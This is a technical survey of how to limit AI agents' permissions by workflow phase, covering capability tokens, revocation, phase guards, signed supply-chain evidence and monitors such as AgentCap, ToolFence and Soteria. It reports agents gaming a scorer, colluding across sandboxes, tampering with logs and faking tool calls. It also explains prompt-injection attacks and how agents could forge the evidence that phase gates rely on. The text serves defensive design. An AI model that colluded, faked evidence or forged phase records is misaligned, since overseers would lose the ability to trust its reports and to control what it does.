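The model supplies the declared intent, and the policy engine checks only that the intent is on the approved list for that capability, so the declaration isn't evidence of good behaviour. A prerequisite requires the agent to hold a valid token for each prerequisite capability, but a token to run the tests doesn't show that the tests passed. A team that used AgentCap to enforce phases would still need a guard that examined the result.

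The signature protects facts that were fixed when the policy engine issued the token. A one-use token's signature remains valid after the token is used, so the gateway needs a live record of the remaining budget. It also needs an up-to-date record of revoked tokens. The other checks use information available at the time of the call. The gateway compares the token's expiry with its clock, the named agent with the one presenting the token, and the permitted action and resource with those in the call.

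An agent may pass a token to another agent in the same session. If a, r, b, e and d are the parent token's action, resource, budget, expiry and remaining number of handovers, the child token must satisfy:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The last condition ensures that every chain of handovers ends. The first two make AgentCap less flexible than macaroons. For example, a parent that may write to a whole branch can't use this rule to give a helper permission to write to only one file, because the child's resource must be the same as the parent's.

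### How long a token should live

A short lifetime limits what a thief gains from a stolen token. It also limits how long a token keeps working after it is revoked, if the receiving service checks only the signature and expiry. However, the agent has to renew short-lived tokens more often, and one may expire during an action.

Take the release's testing phase, which lasts 180 minutes. Suppose one run of the test suite takes four minutes and needs a valid token throughout. If the agent renews its token on a fixed schedule, a thief copies the token at a random moment, and test runs also start at random moments, the figures are:

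| Token lifetime | Tokens needed | Average time left on a stolen token | Chance that a test run outlasts its token | Total time the agent can run tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 36 | 2.5 minutes | 80% | 180 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 12 | 7.5 minutes | 27% | 180 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 3 | 30 minutes | 7% | 180 minutes |
| 180 minutes | 1 | 90 minutes | 2% | 180 minutes |

Fixed renewal makes the five-minute token nearly unusable, but the agent could request a new token before each run. It would need at most 45 tokens, because no more than 45 runs fit into the phase, and a token would expire mid-run only if the run took longer than five minutes. It therefore makes sense to set a token's lifetime somewhat longer than the action it permits.

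Issuing tokens this often takes almost no computing time. AgentCap's sample payment policy limits each token to 30 seconds and one use, and the policy engine takes a median of 67 microseconds to issue one. The larger drawback is that agents depend on the issuing service. If that service fails for ten minutes, an agent with five-minute tokens has to stop, while an agent with a three-hour token will probably be unaffected.

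### When the agent itself is misdirected

The last column of the table is the same in every row because an agent following a planted instruction can renew its token as easily as one following the user's. 36 short tokens therefore give it the same three hours of access as one long token. Expiry protects against a holder who can't renew the token, such as a thief with a copy or the agent itself once its phase has ended.

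Suresh and Gao tested this in a small controlled scenario with three malicious calls. An agent with standing permissions made all three. A comparison system that limited only lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before the budget ran out. AgentCap completed the intended work and blocked all three malicious calls.

AgentCap blocked them by checking the order of the work and the source of important values. Its policy marks certain arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, as sensitive and labels each source of information as trusted or untrusted. If the recipient's account number appears only in a document the agent has read, the policy engine refuses to issue a token. If the user also gave that number, the engine allows the payment. Similarly, the commit hash in the release token prevents an agent that obeys a planted instruction at 17:42 from using that token to upload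 different code.

Suresh and Gao also ran AgentCap on two sets of tests in which an attacker plants text to redirect an agent. AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054. An attack counts as successful if the agent takes the action the attacker wanted.

| Test and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
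|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 65.4% |

Without an attack, AgentCap reduced task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. It can refuse a legitimate call that lacks a prerequisite or a trusted source for an argument. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o exploited arguments the policy didn't protect or information it hadn't labelled. The others aimed only to make the agent write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

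These results depend on good policies. Suresh and Gao wrote theirs by hand after reading the benchmark's tools and user tasks, then finalized them before the tests. A team whose agent meets unexpected tasks can't prepare as well. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks, AgentCap completed 78% of tasks. Progent, a rival system whose policies the model writes at run time, completed 68%. Each figure comes from a single run.

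The trust score could cause another problem over a long job, because a harmless mistake could block work for hours. By default an agent starts at 0.8, each refusal or anomaly multiplies its score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap to 1. The sample payment policy requires a score of at least 0.8. A single refusal would lower the starting score to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal outcomes in a row before it could make a payment.

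### Revocation through a chain of agents

Revocation withdraws a permission before it expires, and it becomes complicated when agents pass permissions to one another. Suppose the team lets a planning agent publish, and the planning agent passes that permission to the release agent. Both agents can then publish, whether or not the team also gave the release agent permission directly. But if the team revokes the planning agent's permission, the release agent should lose its own unless it also had a direct grant.

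*RESIDUALAUTH* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of histories like this to show that a system must remember where each permission came from, as well as which permissions are current, to apply a later revocation correctly.

The system also needs a rule for grants further down the chain. Under *cascading* revocation, it deletes any grant whose giver has lost the right to make it. Under a *persistent* rule, such grants stay on record but have no effect unless the giver's permission returns. Cascading revocation suits phase limits better. Under the persistent rule, if a job returned to publishing and the planning agent regained its permission, every grant that agent had made during the first publishing phase would take effect again.

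Choi and colleagues calculated how much data a system must store to track one kind of permission for N agents besides the owner. If nobody can revoke anything, it needs about N bits, one per agent to record whether it has the permission. The persistent rule needs about N² bits, one for each possible grant from one party to another. With ten agents, that is about 100 bits instead of 10.

In the proof, the owner authorises agent 1, agent 1 authorises agent 2, and so on down a chain. Adding a direct grant from an earlier member to a later one doesn't change who has permission or who can reach whom through the chain. With ten agents there are 45 possible shortcuts of this kind, so about 35 trillion sets of grants produce the same list of current permissions. But if the owner and agents revoke every other grant to a shortcut's recipient, that agent keeps its permission only if the shortcut exists.

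A summary in an agent's memory can easily lose details that determine what the agent is permitted to do, even if they would take only a hundred bits to store. Choi and colleagues had two models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, update a short memory as grants and revocations arrived. The models then judged requests in pairs of histories that called for opposite answers. Working from their own memories, Qwen3.6 got both answers right in 57 of 96 pairs and Gemma 4 in 61. With an exact record of the grants, which would have fitted within the same memory limit, they got both right in 94 and 88 pairs.

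In a separate test, a Qwen model attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two sets of runs. In one set, the system only advised the model, and all eight actions took effect. In the other, a gate checked each action against a trusted record and blocked all eight, as it was bound to do if the record was accurate. The gate did not reduce the number of attempts.

AgentCap's gateway checks every handover from the last agent back to the original token, and refuses the call if any handover has been revoked. An agent that also has access through a second, independent chain of handovers would have to present a token from that chain. With macaroons, the issuing service can delete its record of the root key, which cancels every token derived from it. Cancelling only one branch requires planning ahead, for instance by adding a third-party caveat that requires a fresh check against a revocation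 list.

### What the token permits and what the task permits

A valid token may still allow more than the current job requires. For example, the team might have a reusable capability to upload any of its packages when the job involves only one. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that manages agents much as an operating system manages programs. In this runtime, a capability determines what an agent may do to a resource, while a *Task Authority Manifest*, written by the operator, sets the maximum authority for the task.

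An action must be allowed by both the agent's capabilities and the task's manifest. It must also fit the resource budget and pass either a fixed policy or human approval. Human approval can't replace a missing capability or override the manifest. If a planted instruction leads the release agent to request adding a new maintainer and a tired colleague clicks "approve", the runtime still blocks the action unless the agent has that capability and the manifest allows it.

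For a one-time approval, the runtime issues a capability that works once. When the agent resumes, the runtime checks the original request again, including its exact arguments, and repeats the checks just before sending the action.

Agent libOS also specifies when a failed upload counts as a use of a one-use permission. If the connection fails during the upload, the package may or may not have reached the registry. If the runtime can confirm that the upload never started, it restores the use. Otherwise it counts the permission as used and does not retry automatically, which avoids a duplicate upload but may leave the agent waiting for help. Long jobs often restart from saved copies of an agent, and an old copy could contain permissions that the team has since withdrawn. When the runtime starts a new agent from a saved copy, it removes expired and revoked grants, and any grants with a limited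 number of uses.

The ceiling is only firm if the operator writes an explicit manifest. Without one, the runtime creates a default record, and the operator can later grant permissions beyond it. In the current version of the format, an empty list of permitted outside effects means "none" and a missing list means "no extra limit", but in older records even an empty list meant "no limit".

In Zhang's tests, the runtime completed all 33 tasks safely, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals in 119 cases of each kind. Another 12 workflow runs with a real model were also safe and successful. Zhang presents these as results for one configuration, and there were too few tests to estimate how often the system would fail in use.

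### OAuth standards in late 2026

OAuth is the family of standards that lets one online service act for a user at another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains it, is working on short-lived tokens tied to a single transaction. The main document is *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), whose eleventh revision is dated 30 July. By late August the working group had reached consensus on the draft. It aims to submit the draft in December 2026 for approval by the IETF's steering group.

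A transaction token carries the identity of the user or program, the purpose of the request and details such as the item and quantity in a purchase. It should last minutes or less, and the example in the draft lasts 360 seconds. The issuing service must not issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a client can exchange for new tokens. Tulshibagwale and colleagues warn that a thief can replay a transaction token while it is valid. A service can prevent this by recording each token's transaction number until the token expires, but this may be impractical when several copies of the service don't share records.

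These tokens are less strict than the research designs in two ways. Each service must pass the token on unchanged, so it can't narrow the token for the next service. The token may also outlive the credential the client exchanged for it, whereas a child token in AgentCap can never outlive its parent.

A transaction token is valid only within one trust domain, roughly one organisation's systems, so the release agent couldn't present it to a public registry. A separate OAuth draft covers passing identity and authorisation between domains. It had passed the steering group by June 2026 and was awaiting publication, according to the IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026).

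Standards written specifically for agents are at an earlier stage. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes replacing the token each time work passes to another agent, while keeping the original user's identity in the new token. In May it was still an individual proposal, due to expire on 23 November unless Raut renewed it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends ways to use existing standards for agents instead of defining a new protocol. An IETF working group adopted this draft and replaced it with its own version in September.

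Two more proposals build on existing OAuth extensions. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several of them to cover user consent and delegation through more than one agent. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026) adds sender-constrained tokens, which work only for a client that can prove it has a particular secret key. This protects against theft more directly than a short lifetime, since a copied token is useless without the key. *DAAP* leaves policy languages and records of spent budgets to other specifications, so a team that wants a limit such as "one upload, during publishing" would still have to define and enforce it itself.

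## How a system can verify which phase an agent is in

If a token works only during publishing, the workflow service must determine when publishing has begun. An agent that controls the evidence the service relies on can cause it to record that publishing has begun, and so gain publishing permissions, when the work hasn't met the conditions for that phase.

The agent might do this by mistake, for example by skimming a long log and reporting that every test passed when two had failed. An attacker might cause it by adding a sentence to a bug report that tells the agent to declare testing finished. The agent might also falsify the evidence deliberately. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that they spent days trying to trick the scoring program and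 also tried to tamper with logs. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) reports that the investigators found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. These agents wanted a better score, not wider permissions, but a guard, like the scoring program, is a check that an agent must pass to continue.

### Five sources of evidence

A system can get the phase from the agent, a classifier, a record of tool calls, an independent system or a person.

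| Evidence | Who could falsify it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own statement | The agent, or anyone whose text it obeys | Almost nothing |
| A classifier that reads the transcript | An agent whose actions make the work look further along than it is | A model call at each check, and some wrong verdicts |
| The recorded sequence of tool calls | An agent that makes the expected calls without doing the work | Sending every call through a recorder |
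| A receipt from an independent system | Whoever controls that system, its signing key or its inputs | Running a separate service and protecting its key |
| Human sign-off | Whoever prepares what the person reads | Delay, and attention that fades with repetition |

Many systems rely on the agent to report which phase it is in. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that workflow frameworks control the order of stages but leave the agent to report when a stage is complete. In StateGate, the agent records what it claims to have done, while a separate program holds the official state, which the agent can't write to. Before the work moves to the next stage, a validator looks for supporting files on disk. Because ordinary code makes this check, it works equally well throughout a long run, whereas an instruction in a prompt may lose influence as the transcript grows. But a file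 is good evidence only if the agent couldn't have written it. If the agent writes the test report, for example, the check still depends on the agent's own claim.

Huang and colleagues move a condition into code only if software can decide whether it holds and a lasting record can prove it. "All tests pass" meets both requirements, unlike "the agent understands the bug." Deciding whether the agent may leave the inspection phase therefore requires somebody's judgement or a cruder check, such as whether the agent has filed a diagnosis.

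A classifier can supply some of that judgement. Anthropic uses one to decide which of a coding agent's tool calls may proceed. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own words or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't sway the classifier by explaining itself, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. A phase classifier with the same design would see that the agent ran the tests but not whether they passed. Showing it the output would solve that problem but expose it to any instructions planted there.

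A record of tool calls is better evidence of what happened than the agent's own transcript, as long as a monitor records the calls as they pass through it. An agent can fake a call in its transcript but can't add one to the monitor's record without making it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally describes such a monitor, which may, for example, revoke a tool once the agent has read untrusted content. The agent still chooses its calls, though, and "ran the test command" could mean that it ran one trivial test. The record is therefore more useful for closing a phase than for opening one, since an agent gains no authority by making the monitor take a permission away.

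A receipt comes from the system that did the work. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that whoever receives an agent's action attest to the receipt for it. For the release, a build service could run the tests and sign the result. An agent can't alter the signed result without being detected, but it may influence what the service tests.

Human sign-off may be less safe than it sounds, because people approve most of what they see. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. The results of an Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers are more worrying. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, while the classifier caught 89%, according to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug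 14*.

Both figures concern single commands. Someone who approves three phase changes in a ten-hour job can give each one more attention than someone who answers a prompt every few minutes. But even a careful reviewer who sees only the agent's summary is relying on the agent's own account. The reviewer needs to see the code changes and test results in their original systems, and to give approval through a channel the agent can't use.

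### When the agent can open the phase itself

Zhang and Zhang explain why the source of the evidence matters. An agent's permissions limit its actions, and so limit the evidence it can produce. An agent that can't run tests, for example, can't produce a genuine record of having run them. But each new phase may let it produce evidence that opens another. If it can produce all the evidence it needs, it can advance through the phases until it reaches the ceiling. The phases then add no security bound beyond the ceiling itself.

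A team can check its own design with a procedure based on their argument:

1. Start with the permissions of the first phase.
2. For each phase not yet included, ask whether an agent with the permissions collected so far could satisfy its guard.
3. If it could, add that phase's permissions, as far as the ceiling allows.
4. Repeat until a full round adds nothing.

In step 2, the team checks whether any possible behaviour would satisfy the guard, even if a well-behaved agent would be unlikely to do it. The team can consider the phases in any order and get the same result, because extra permissions never make a guard harder to satisfy. The four-phase release needs at most six checks: three in the first round, two in the second and one in the third.

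Suppose the release has these guards:

| Phase | What must be true before the agent can enter |
|---|---|
| Editing | The agent has filed a diagnosis of the bug |
| Testing | The branch contains a new commit |
| Publishing | A test report on the branch says that every test passed |

The agent starts in the inspecting phase and can only read. It can file a diagnosis, right or wrong, so the first round adds editing and permission to write to the branch. The agent can then make a commit, so the second round adds testing. It can also record in a file that every test passed, so the same round adds publishing. The agent now has every permission below the ceiling, and it could have reached publishing without running any tests.

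In another version of this setup, only the publishing guard is different. A separate build service tests each commit in its own environment, using a copy of the tests that the agent can't edit. It signs the result and the commit's hash together with a key the agent can't reach. The upload token works only for a package built from that commit.

The first round again adds editing, and the second again adds testing. That second round also adds permission to upload commits that pass, because the agent can get a genuine signature from the service by committing code that passes. It can't forge the signature, so no later round adds permission to upload commits that fail.

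| Step | With a report the agent can write | With a signed result for the exact commit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Read | Read |
| Round 1 | Write source | Write source |
| Round 2 | Run tests; upload any commit | Run tests; upload commits that pass |
| Never reachable below the ceiling | Nothing | Uploading commits that fail |

The signed result prevents a half-finished version that fails the tests from going out in the second hour, whatever instructions the agent has read, though a version with a hidden flaw that the tests miss can still go out. The tests also need protection, because an agent that could delete a failing test could then get a genuine signature for bad code.

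To keep the agent from uploading anything on its own, the team needs to make uploads depend on a condition that the agent can't meet through its own work. Zhang and Zhang suggest a human countersignature, a condition based on the clock or calendar, or an evaluation that the agent can't run on itself. If a maintainer must also sign the commit, the agent can only read, write and run tests until the maintainer signs. This assumes that the agent can't persuade the maintainer to sign.

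The result is an upper limit on what the agent could be permitted to do. It may include permissions that no single run would reach, because the procedure doesn't check whether the necessary steps can all happen in the same run. Step 2 also has no general solution when an agent can run programs, so a cautious team will count a guard as satisfiable unless it can explain why it isn't.

A guard that the agent could satisfy dishonestly is still useful if the agent is honest, because the guard withholds the publishing permission until the work requires it. The guard also records when and why each permission became active. Zhang and Zhang classify this as a gain in reliability and advise against presenting it as protection from an attacker.

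The same reasoning applies to schemes that give an agent more freedom as its record improves. If good performance can remove the last limit, the scheme can guarantee only that the agent will stay within the highest level of freedom its own conduct can reach, whatever its level today.

### Signed steps in software supply chains

Software projects have an established way to prove who carried out each step of a release. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) describe a framework, *in-toto*, in which the project owner signs a *layout* that lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and rules for the input and output files. Whoever performs a step then signs a record of the command, the hashes of the input and output files, and details such as whether the command reported an error.

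A layout for the release might look like this:

| Step | Who may sign | Files in | Files out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Release agent | Previous source | Source at commit 9e41c7 |
| Test | Build service | Source from the edit step | None |
| Package | Build service | Source from the edit step | Package for version 2.4.1 |

The verifier first checks that the layout has the owner's signature and hasn't expired. It then checks that every step has enough records signed with the permitted keys, and that the files entering each step have the same hashes as those that left the previous step. If the agent changes one line between testing and packaging, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. The layout can also require inspections of the finished package, for example to confirm that it contains no extra files.

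With in-toto, the person installing the software runs these checks, but a monitor could instead run them before allowing an agent to publish. The delay would be small, because verification added less than 0.6 seconds to an installation in Torres-Arias and colleagues' measurements.

The framework treats a dishonest participant like a stolen key, which suits an agent that may be following planted instructions. The release agent's key lets it sign only for editing, so a misdirected agent could submit bad source code but couldn't sign for a test that never took place.

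Testing is still a weak point because it produces no files. If the build service falsely reports that the tests passed, no later step receives a file whose hash would reveal the forgery. Torres-Arias and colleagues call this a fake-check. To make it harder, the layout can set a threshold that requires, for example, two services with separate keys to report the same result.

in-toto's developers also examined 30 past attacks on software supply chains, 23 of which did not involve a compromised key. They estimated that three real deployments of in-toto would have stopped 83%, 90% and 100% of the attacks. The deployments differed on five attacks with compromised keys, largely because some required several signatures for important steps. These estimates were made in hindsight and concern attacks on conventional software, so they don't show how often in-toto would catch a misdirected agent.

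Kainan and Hershman note that a signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true or complete. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) likewise warns against treating proof of a step as proof that the work met its requirements or that a person authorised it. *SoK* (2024), an analysis of supply-chain security, points out that in-toto has no method of its own for linking keys to identities. The team has to make sure that the "build service" key belongs to the build service and that none of the agent's tools can use it.

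Kainan and Hershman use in-toto's format to link a code change to the agent sessions that produced it. In their design, the session logs and the signing key are outside the agent's reach, and a gate blocks the change if evidence is missing or a log doesn't match its hash. GitHub treats a required check that reports "skipped" as satisfied, so the evidence check has to fail when it finds no evidence. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but report no results from running the system.

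### Phase gates in Rel(AI)Build

Rel(AI)Build is a control layer for AI coding tools that puts phase rules into ordinary code. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, describes seven active phases, which run from writing the specification to finalising the work, and four points at which a person must approve. The main gates are:

| Event | What the gate requires |
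|---|---|
| Starting a phase | The previous phase has a recorded end |
| Ending a phase | The phase has a recorded start, and a receipt for each specialist agent that had to take part |
| Ending the specification phase on more critical work | A receipt for the specification reviewer |
| Ending a phase in which another agent wrote files | A clean security scan of the added lines |
| Repeating an automatic fix | No more than three attempts, after which a person takes over |

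Madatha points out that persuasive language can't get past these gates, because code makes the decision. False inputs might still get past them. The coding agent itself calls the commands that advance the phase and record which specialists took part, and an agent that coordinates others starts the security scan. A receipt based on an agent's report of a delegation is weaker evidence than one signed by the specialist's system. The phase record is a file in the project's folder, and if an agent could edit it, the procedure above would add every later phase at once. The remedy is to store the phase record where no agent can write to it and to accept scan results only from a separate service.

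Madatha concedes that some records depend on the agent's cooperation. When an agent changes a file, it is supposed to run a command that links the file to a requirement. An agent that skips this step can still make the edit, and the system flags the unexplained file only at its next check. Madatha describes this as "an honor-system component inside an otherwise deterministic control plane". Any program running under the same user account can also read the key for the default stamp on the list of installed agent definitions and forge the stamp. An organisation's own signing key would fix this, but the current version doesn't support one.

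Another limitation is that Rel(AI)Build's gates control when work can move to the next phase, while its tool permissions depend on an agent's role. It has five levels of permission, from read-only agents to unrestricted coordinators. An operations agent has shell access and deployment tools in every phase. In the release, such an agent could have standing permission to publish, and the phase gates alone wouldn't block an early upload. To limit tools by phase, a monitor would have to allow only those that both the agent's role and the current phase permit.

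To test the controls, Madatha introduced 45 deliberate violations: 10 altered files, 15 agents with tools above their level, and 20 forbidden commands or file paths. The controls caught all of them. The phase gates also blocked progress when phases were out of order or when a receipt or scan was missing. Madatha stresses that these tests show only that each control catches the inputs it was written to catch, not how well the system works in practice.

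In a trial on one software build, the final gate blocked the merge because one of 26 requirements had code but no registered test. The team added the missing record in a later audit. The gate was useful, but the agent was cooperating, so the trial didn't test what happens when an agent supplies false records.

### Returning to an earlier phase

The release goes back to editing whenever a test fails, so old evidence has to become invalid along with old permissions. The automaton with *untested* and *tested* states ensures this by tracking every write. A signed result that names the exact commit becomes invalid even if the monitor misses a write, because it doesn't apply to the new commit. A person's approval should name the commit for the same reason.

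Returning to the editing phase restores the agent's write permission, so that transition needs a guard too. This guard can be lenient because the agent could already enter that phase at the start of the job, but the guard on publishing should be strict.

In Rel(AI)Build, a reviewer's rejection sends the work back to the start of the phase under review. The system keeps the phase's original end time, marks the phase for re-entry, and adds the rejection to its log. The agent's limit of three automatic fixes then resets, because Madatha treats the rejection as a new instruction.

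Limits on repeated attempts matter even when the agent can't forge a result. Suppose a faulty commit has an independent 5% chance of passing an unreliable test suite on each attempt. An agent that can try 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one signed pass, compared with 14% for an agent limited to three attempts. The build service can reduce this risk by running the suite several times on each commit and requiring every run to pass.

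Recording the wrong phase can also block legitimate work. If the monitor still lists the release as in testing after the agent has gone back to fix a fault, it will refuse every edit. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) found that enforcement is only as good as the recorded state. It helps when failures are frequent and the record is enough to identify them, but it can do harm when the right action depends on a judgement that can't be made from the record. The agent therefore needs a way to dispute the phase. A dispute should make the system recheck the evidence, but shouldn't change the phase by itself.

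### Sub-agents in different phases

When several agents share a job, they may be in different phases. For example, the release agent may be editing while a sub-agent tests. If the monitor recorded one phase for the whole job, it would either block one of them or give both agents both sets of permissions. It needs to record a separate phase for each sub-task, along with the commit the sub-task concerns. In Anthropic's system, sub-agents go through the same checks as the main agent, and a further classifier can block the handover of work to a sub-agent.

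*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) argues that real systems can't match permissions to tasks this precisely, and that agents should stay within their assignments even when nothing prevents them from going further. Such restraint would help, but a system can't rely on it, because a misled agent may believe it is still within its assignment. A team also doesn't have to match every permission to every task, since phase limits matter most for a few permissions, such as publishing.

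For a group of agents, the team should run the reachable-authority procedure on the combined permissions of all agents that can exchange files or messages. Suppose one agent can edit but not upload, and another can upload but not edit. The second agent may enter publishing when a test report appears in a shared folder. Neither agent can open publishing for itself, but the editing agent can write the report that opens it for the other. The team should be careful about assuming that two agents can't communicate, since the 1,200 agents in the July incident were running in separate sandboxes. Zhang and Zhang leave authority spread across groups of agents as an open problem. In this example, though, requiring a test result signed by the build service restores the bound, because neither agent can produce one for a commit that fails.

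## Benchmark tests of monitors that track phases

The simplest way to give an agent phases is to have it write a plan first and then allow it only the tools for its current step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends this for agents that separate a *planner*, which breaks a request into steps, from an *executor*, which carries them out. In the paper's example, the executor calculates a total cost and then emails the result. It has a calculator but no email tool during the calculation, so a planted instruction to send an email at that point can't succeed.

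The planner finishes before the executor reads any web pages or files, so text in them can't add steps, but it can still affect the contents of a step. If the plan is to summarise an online report and email the summary to the chief executive, whoever controls the report can put a phishing message into an email that the plan allows. The plan is also rigid, so the agent needs a way to make a new one if it turns out to be wrong. Two systems from 2026, ToolFence and Soteria, add checks on each call and a way to recover when the plan is inadequate.

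### ToolFence: permissions in a Petri net

In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a language model called the compiler turns the user's request into a list of permissions. It receives only the request and trusted descriptions of the tools, so planted text can't influence it. Each permission specifies a tool, the tool's effect (such as reading data or sending money), the phase in which the agent may use it, the number of uses, and the source of each sensitive argument.

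An argument's source can be the user's request or the output of a particular tool. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the recipient's account number must appear in what the agent read from that file. An account number from a stranger's email fails this check. A forged bill in that file would pass, because the check tests only where the number came from.

A monitor written in ordinary code then checks every call. It keeps its records as a Petri net, which consists of *places* that hold tokens and *transitions* that move tokens between places. In ToolFence each token carries data, and a transition can happen only if a condition is met. One place holds the current phase, another the permissions, and another the evidence, which is whatever the tools have returned.

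Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and a tool's output contains a planted instruction to pay Mallory instead. The tokens would change as follows:

| Event | Phase | Permission to pay BillPay $100 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task starts | Payment due | One use available | None |
| The agent reads the tool's output | Payment due | One use available | "Mallory" |
| The agent tries to pay Mallory, and the monitor refuses | Payment due | One use available | "Mallory" |
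| The agent tries to pay BillPay, and the monitor reserves the use | Payment due | One use reserved | "Mallory" |
| The payment tool confirms the payment | Paid | No uses left | "Mallory", confirmation |
| The agent tries to pay BillPay again, and the monitor refuses | Paid | No uses left | "Mallory", confirmation |

Mallory's name enters the evidence place, but no transition can turn evidence into a permission. Like Agent libOS, the monitor restores a use only after confirming that the action didn't happen.

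The phase changes only when a receipt confirms that a call succeeded. As with AgentCap, the release would still need a guard that checks the test result.

### How well ToolFence blocks attacks

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. With the model Qwen3-max, the share of attacks that succeeded fell on all of them:

| Benchmark | Where the attacker plants text | Without ToolFence | With ToolFence |
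|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool output | 21.2% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | Tool output and stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB | Several records that the agent reads during a longer task | 76.3% | 29.4% |

ToolFence lowered the agent's task completion rate on AgentDojo from 66.3% to 64.3% when there were no attacks, and raised it from 55.2% to 62.1% under attack.

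CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program and tracks where each value came from. Like ToolFence, it reached 0% on AgentDojo, but the agent completed only 43.1% of tasks when there were no attacks. On 200 AgentDojo cases, CaMeL took 12.95 times as long as an undefended agent, while ToolFence took 1.63 times as long. ToolFence is faster because most calls need only the monitor's check, with no extra call to a model.

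The AgentLAB result is the weakest and the most relevant to long-running agents. In AgentLAB's attacks, the harmful step becomes possible only after several legitimate ones, and the planted text makes the harmful step look like part of the job. The attackers prepared that text against a different model, so an attacker who adapted it to ToolFence might succeed more often.

### Adding a missing permission

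The compiler can't foresee everything. If a user asks the agent to reply to an email with a file from a cloud drive, the compiler might include sending the reply but leave out searching the drive. ToolFence has a procedure for this:

1. The monitor refuses the search and records it as a proposal.
2. A separate model, the reviewer, compares the proposed permission with the user's request. Its instructions are to refuse if the agent would make up a sensitive value, such as a recipient, or if the reviewer is unsure.
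3. If the reviewer approves, the monitor adds the permission to the net.
4. The agent tries the search again, and the monitor checks it like any other call.

The reviewer helped the agent complete more tasks but barely changed the share of attacks that succeeded. On Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3 70B, the agent completed 44.3% of tasks under attack with the reviewer, 35.8% when the defence ran without the reviewer, and 40.1% with no defence. The share of successful attacks was 5.1% with the reviewer and 4.8% without it.

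However, a model can now widen the agent's authority, and that model can be wrong. An attacker can't change the user's request but can influence which permissions the agent asks for. Li and colleagues report that when an attacker spreads instructions across several records, a harmful action can look like a necessary step, and the reviewer may approve a permission that is too broad. ToolFence halves the number of reviews by remembering which kinds of permission the reviewer has approved. One bad approval could therefore affect later sessions, although the monitor still checks the values in each new call.

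A limit on permissions is a ceiling only if no model can raise it during the task. A team could set such a limit, for example by ruling out new maintainers for the release whatever the reviewer decides. The reviewer would then choose only among permissions the user had already accepted as possible.

### Soteria: checking a plan before the first call

ToolFence detects a gap in its permissions when the agent runs into it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks the plan for faults before the agent calls any tool. The agent writes its plan as a set of *states* joined by *transitions*. Each transition makes at most one tool call, and a guard determines whether the agent may take that transition.

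Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The airline has two rules. The agent must first check that the customer hasn't already flown any of the flights, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The agent proposes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, tell the customer that the policy doesn't allow it.

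The plan leaves out the check for flown flights. Soteria's verifier finds the omission by following every route through the plan and listing the calls along it. The plan may cancel a reservation only after a check finds that none of its flights have been flown. The route that ends in a cancellation contains no such check, so the verifier rejects the plan and reports the broken rule. The agent then corrects and resubmits the plan, with up to eight retries in the main experiments.

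The verifier also checks that the agent can't get stuck. The guards "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case. If they were "less than 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours", the verifier would reject the plan, because neither guard would cover a booking exactly 24 hours old.

Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria has a library of verified sub-plans for common procedures such as cancellations and refunds. In one test, the agent produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it. If Soteria runs out of retries, it uses the best partly verified plan.

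The agent can deviate from a verified plan, so a monitor also checks each call against the rules and the record of earlier calls. If the agent tries to cancel a booking without checking whether any of its flights have already been flown, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The agent can then make the check and try again.

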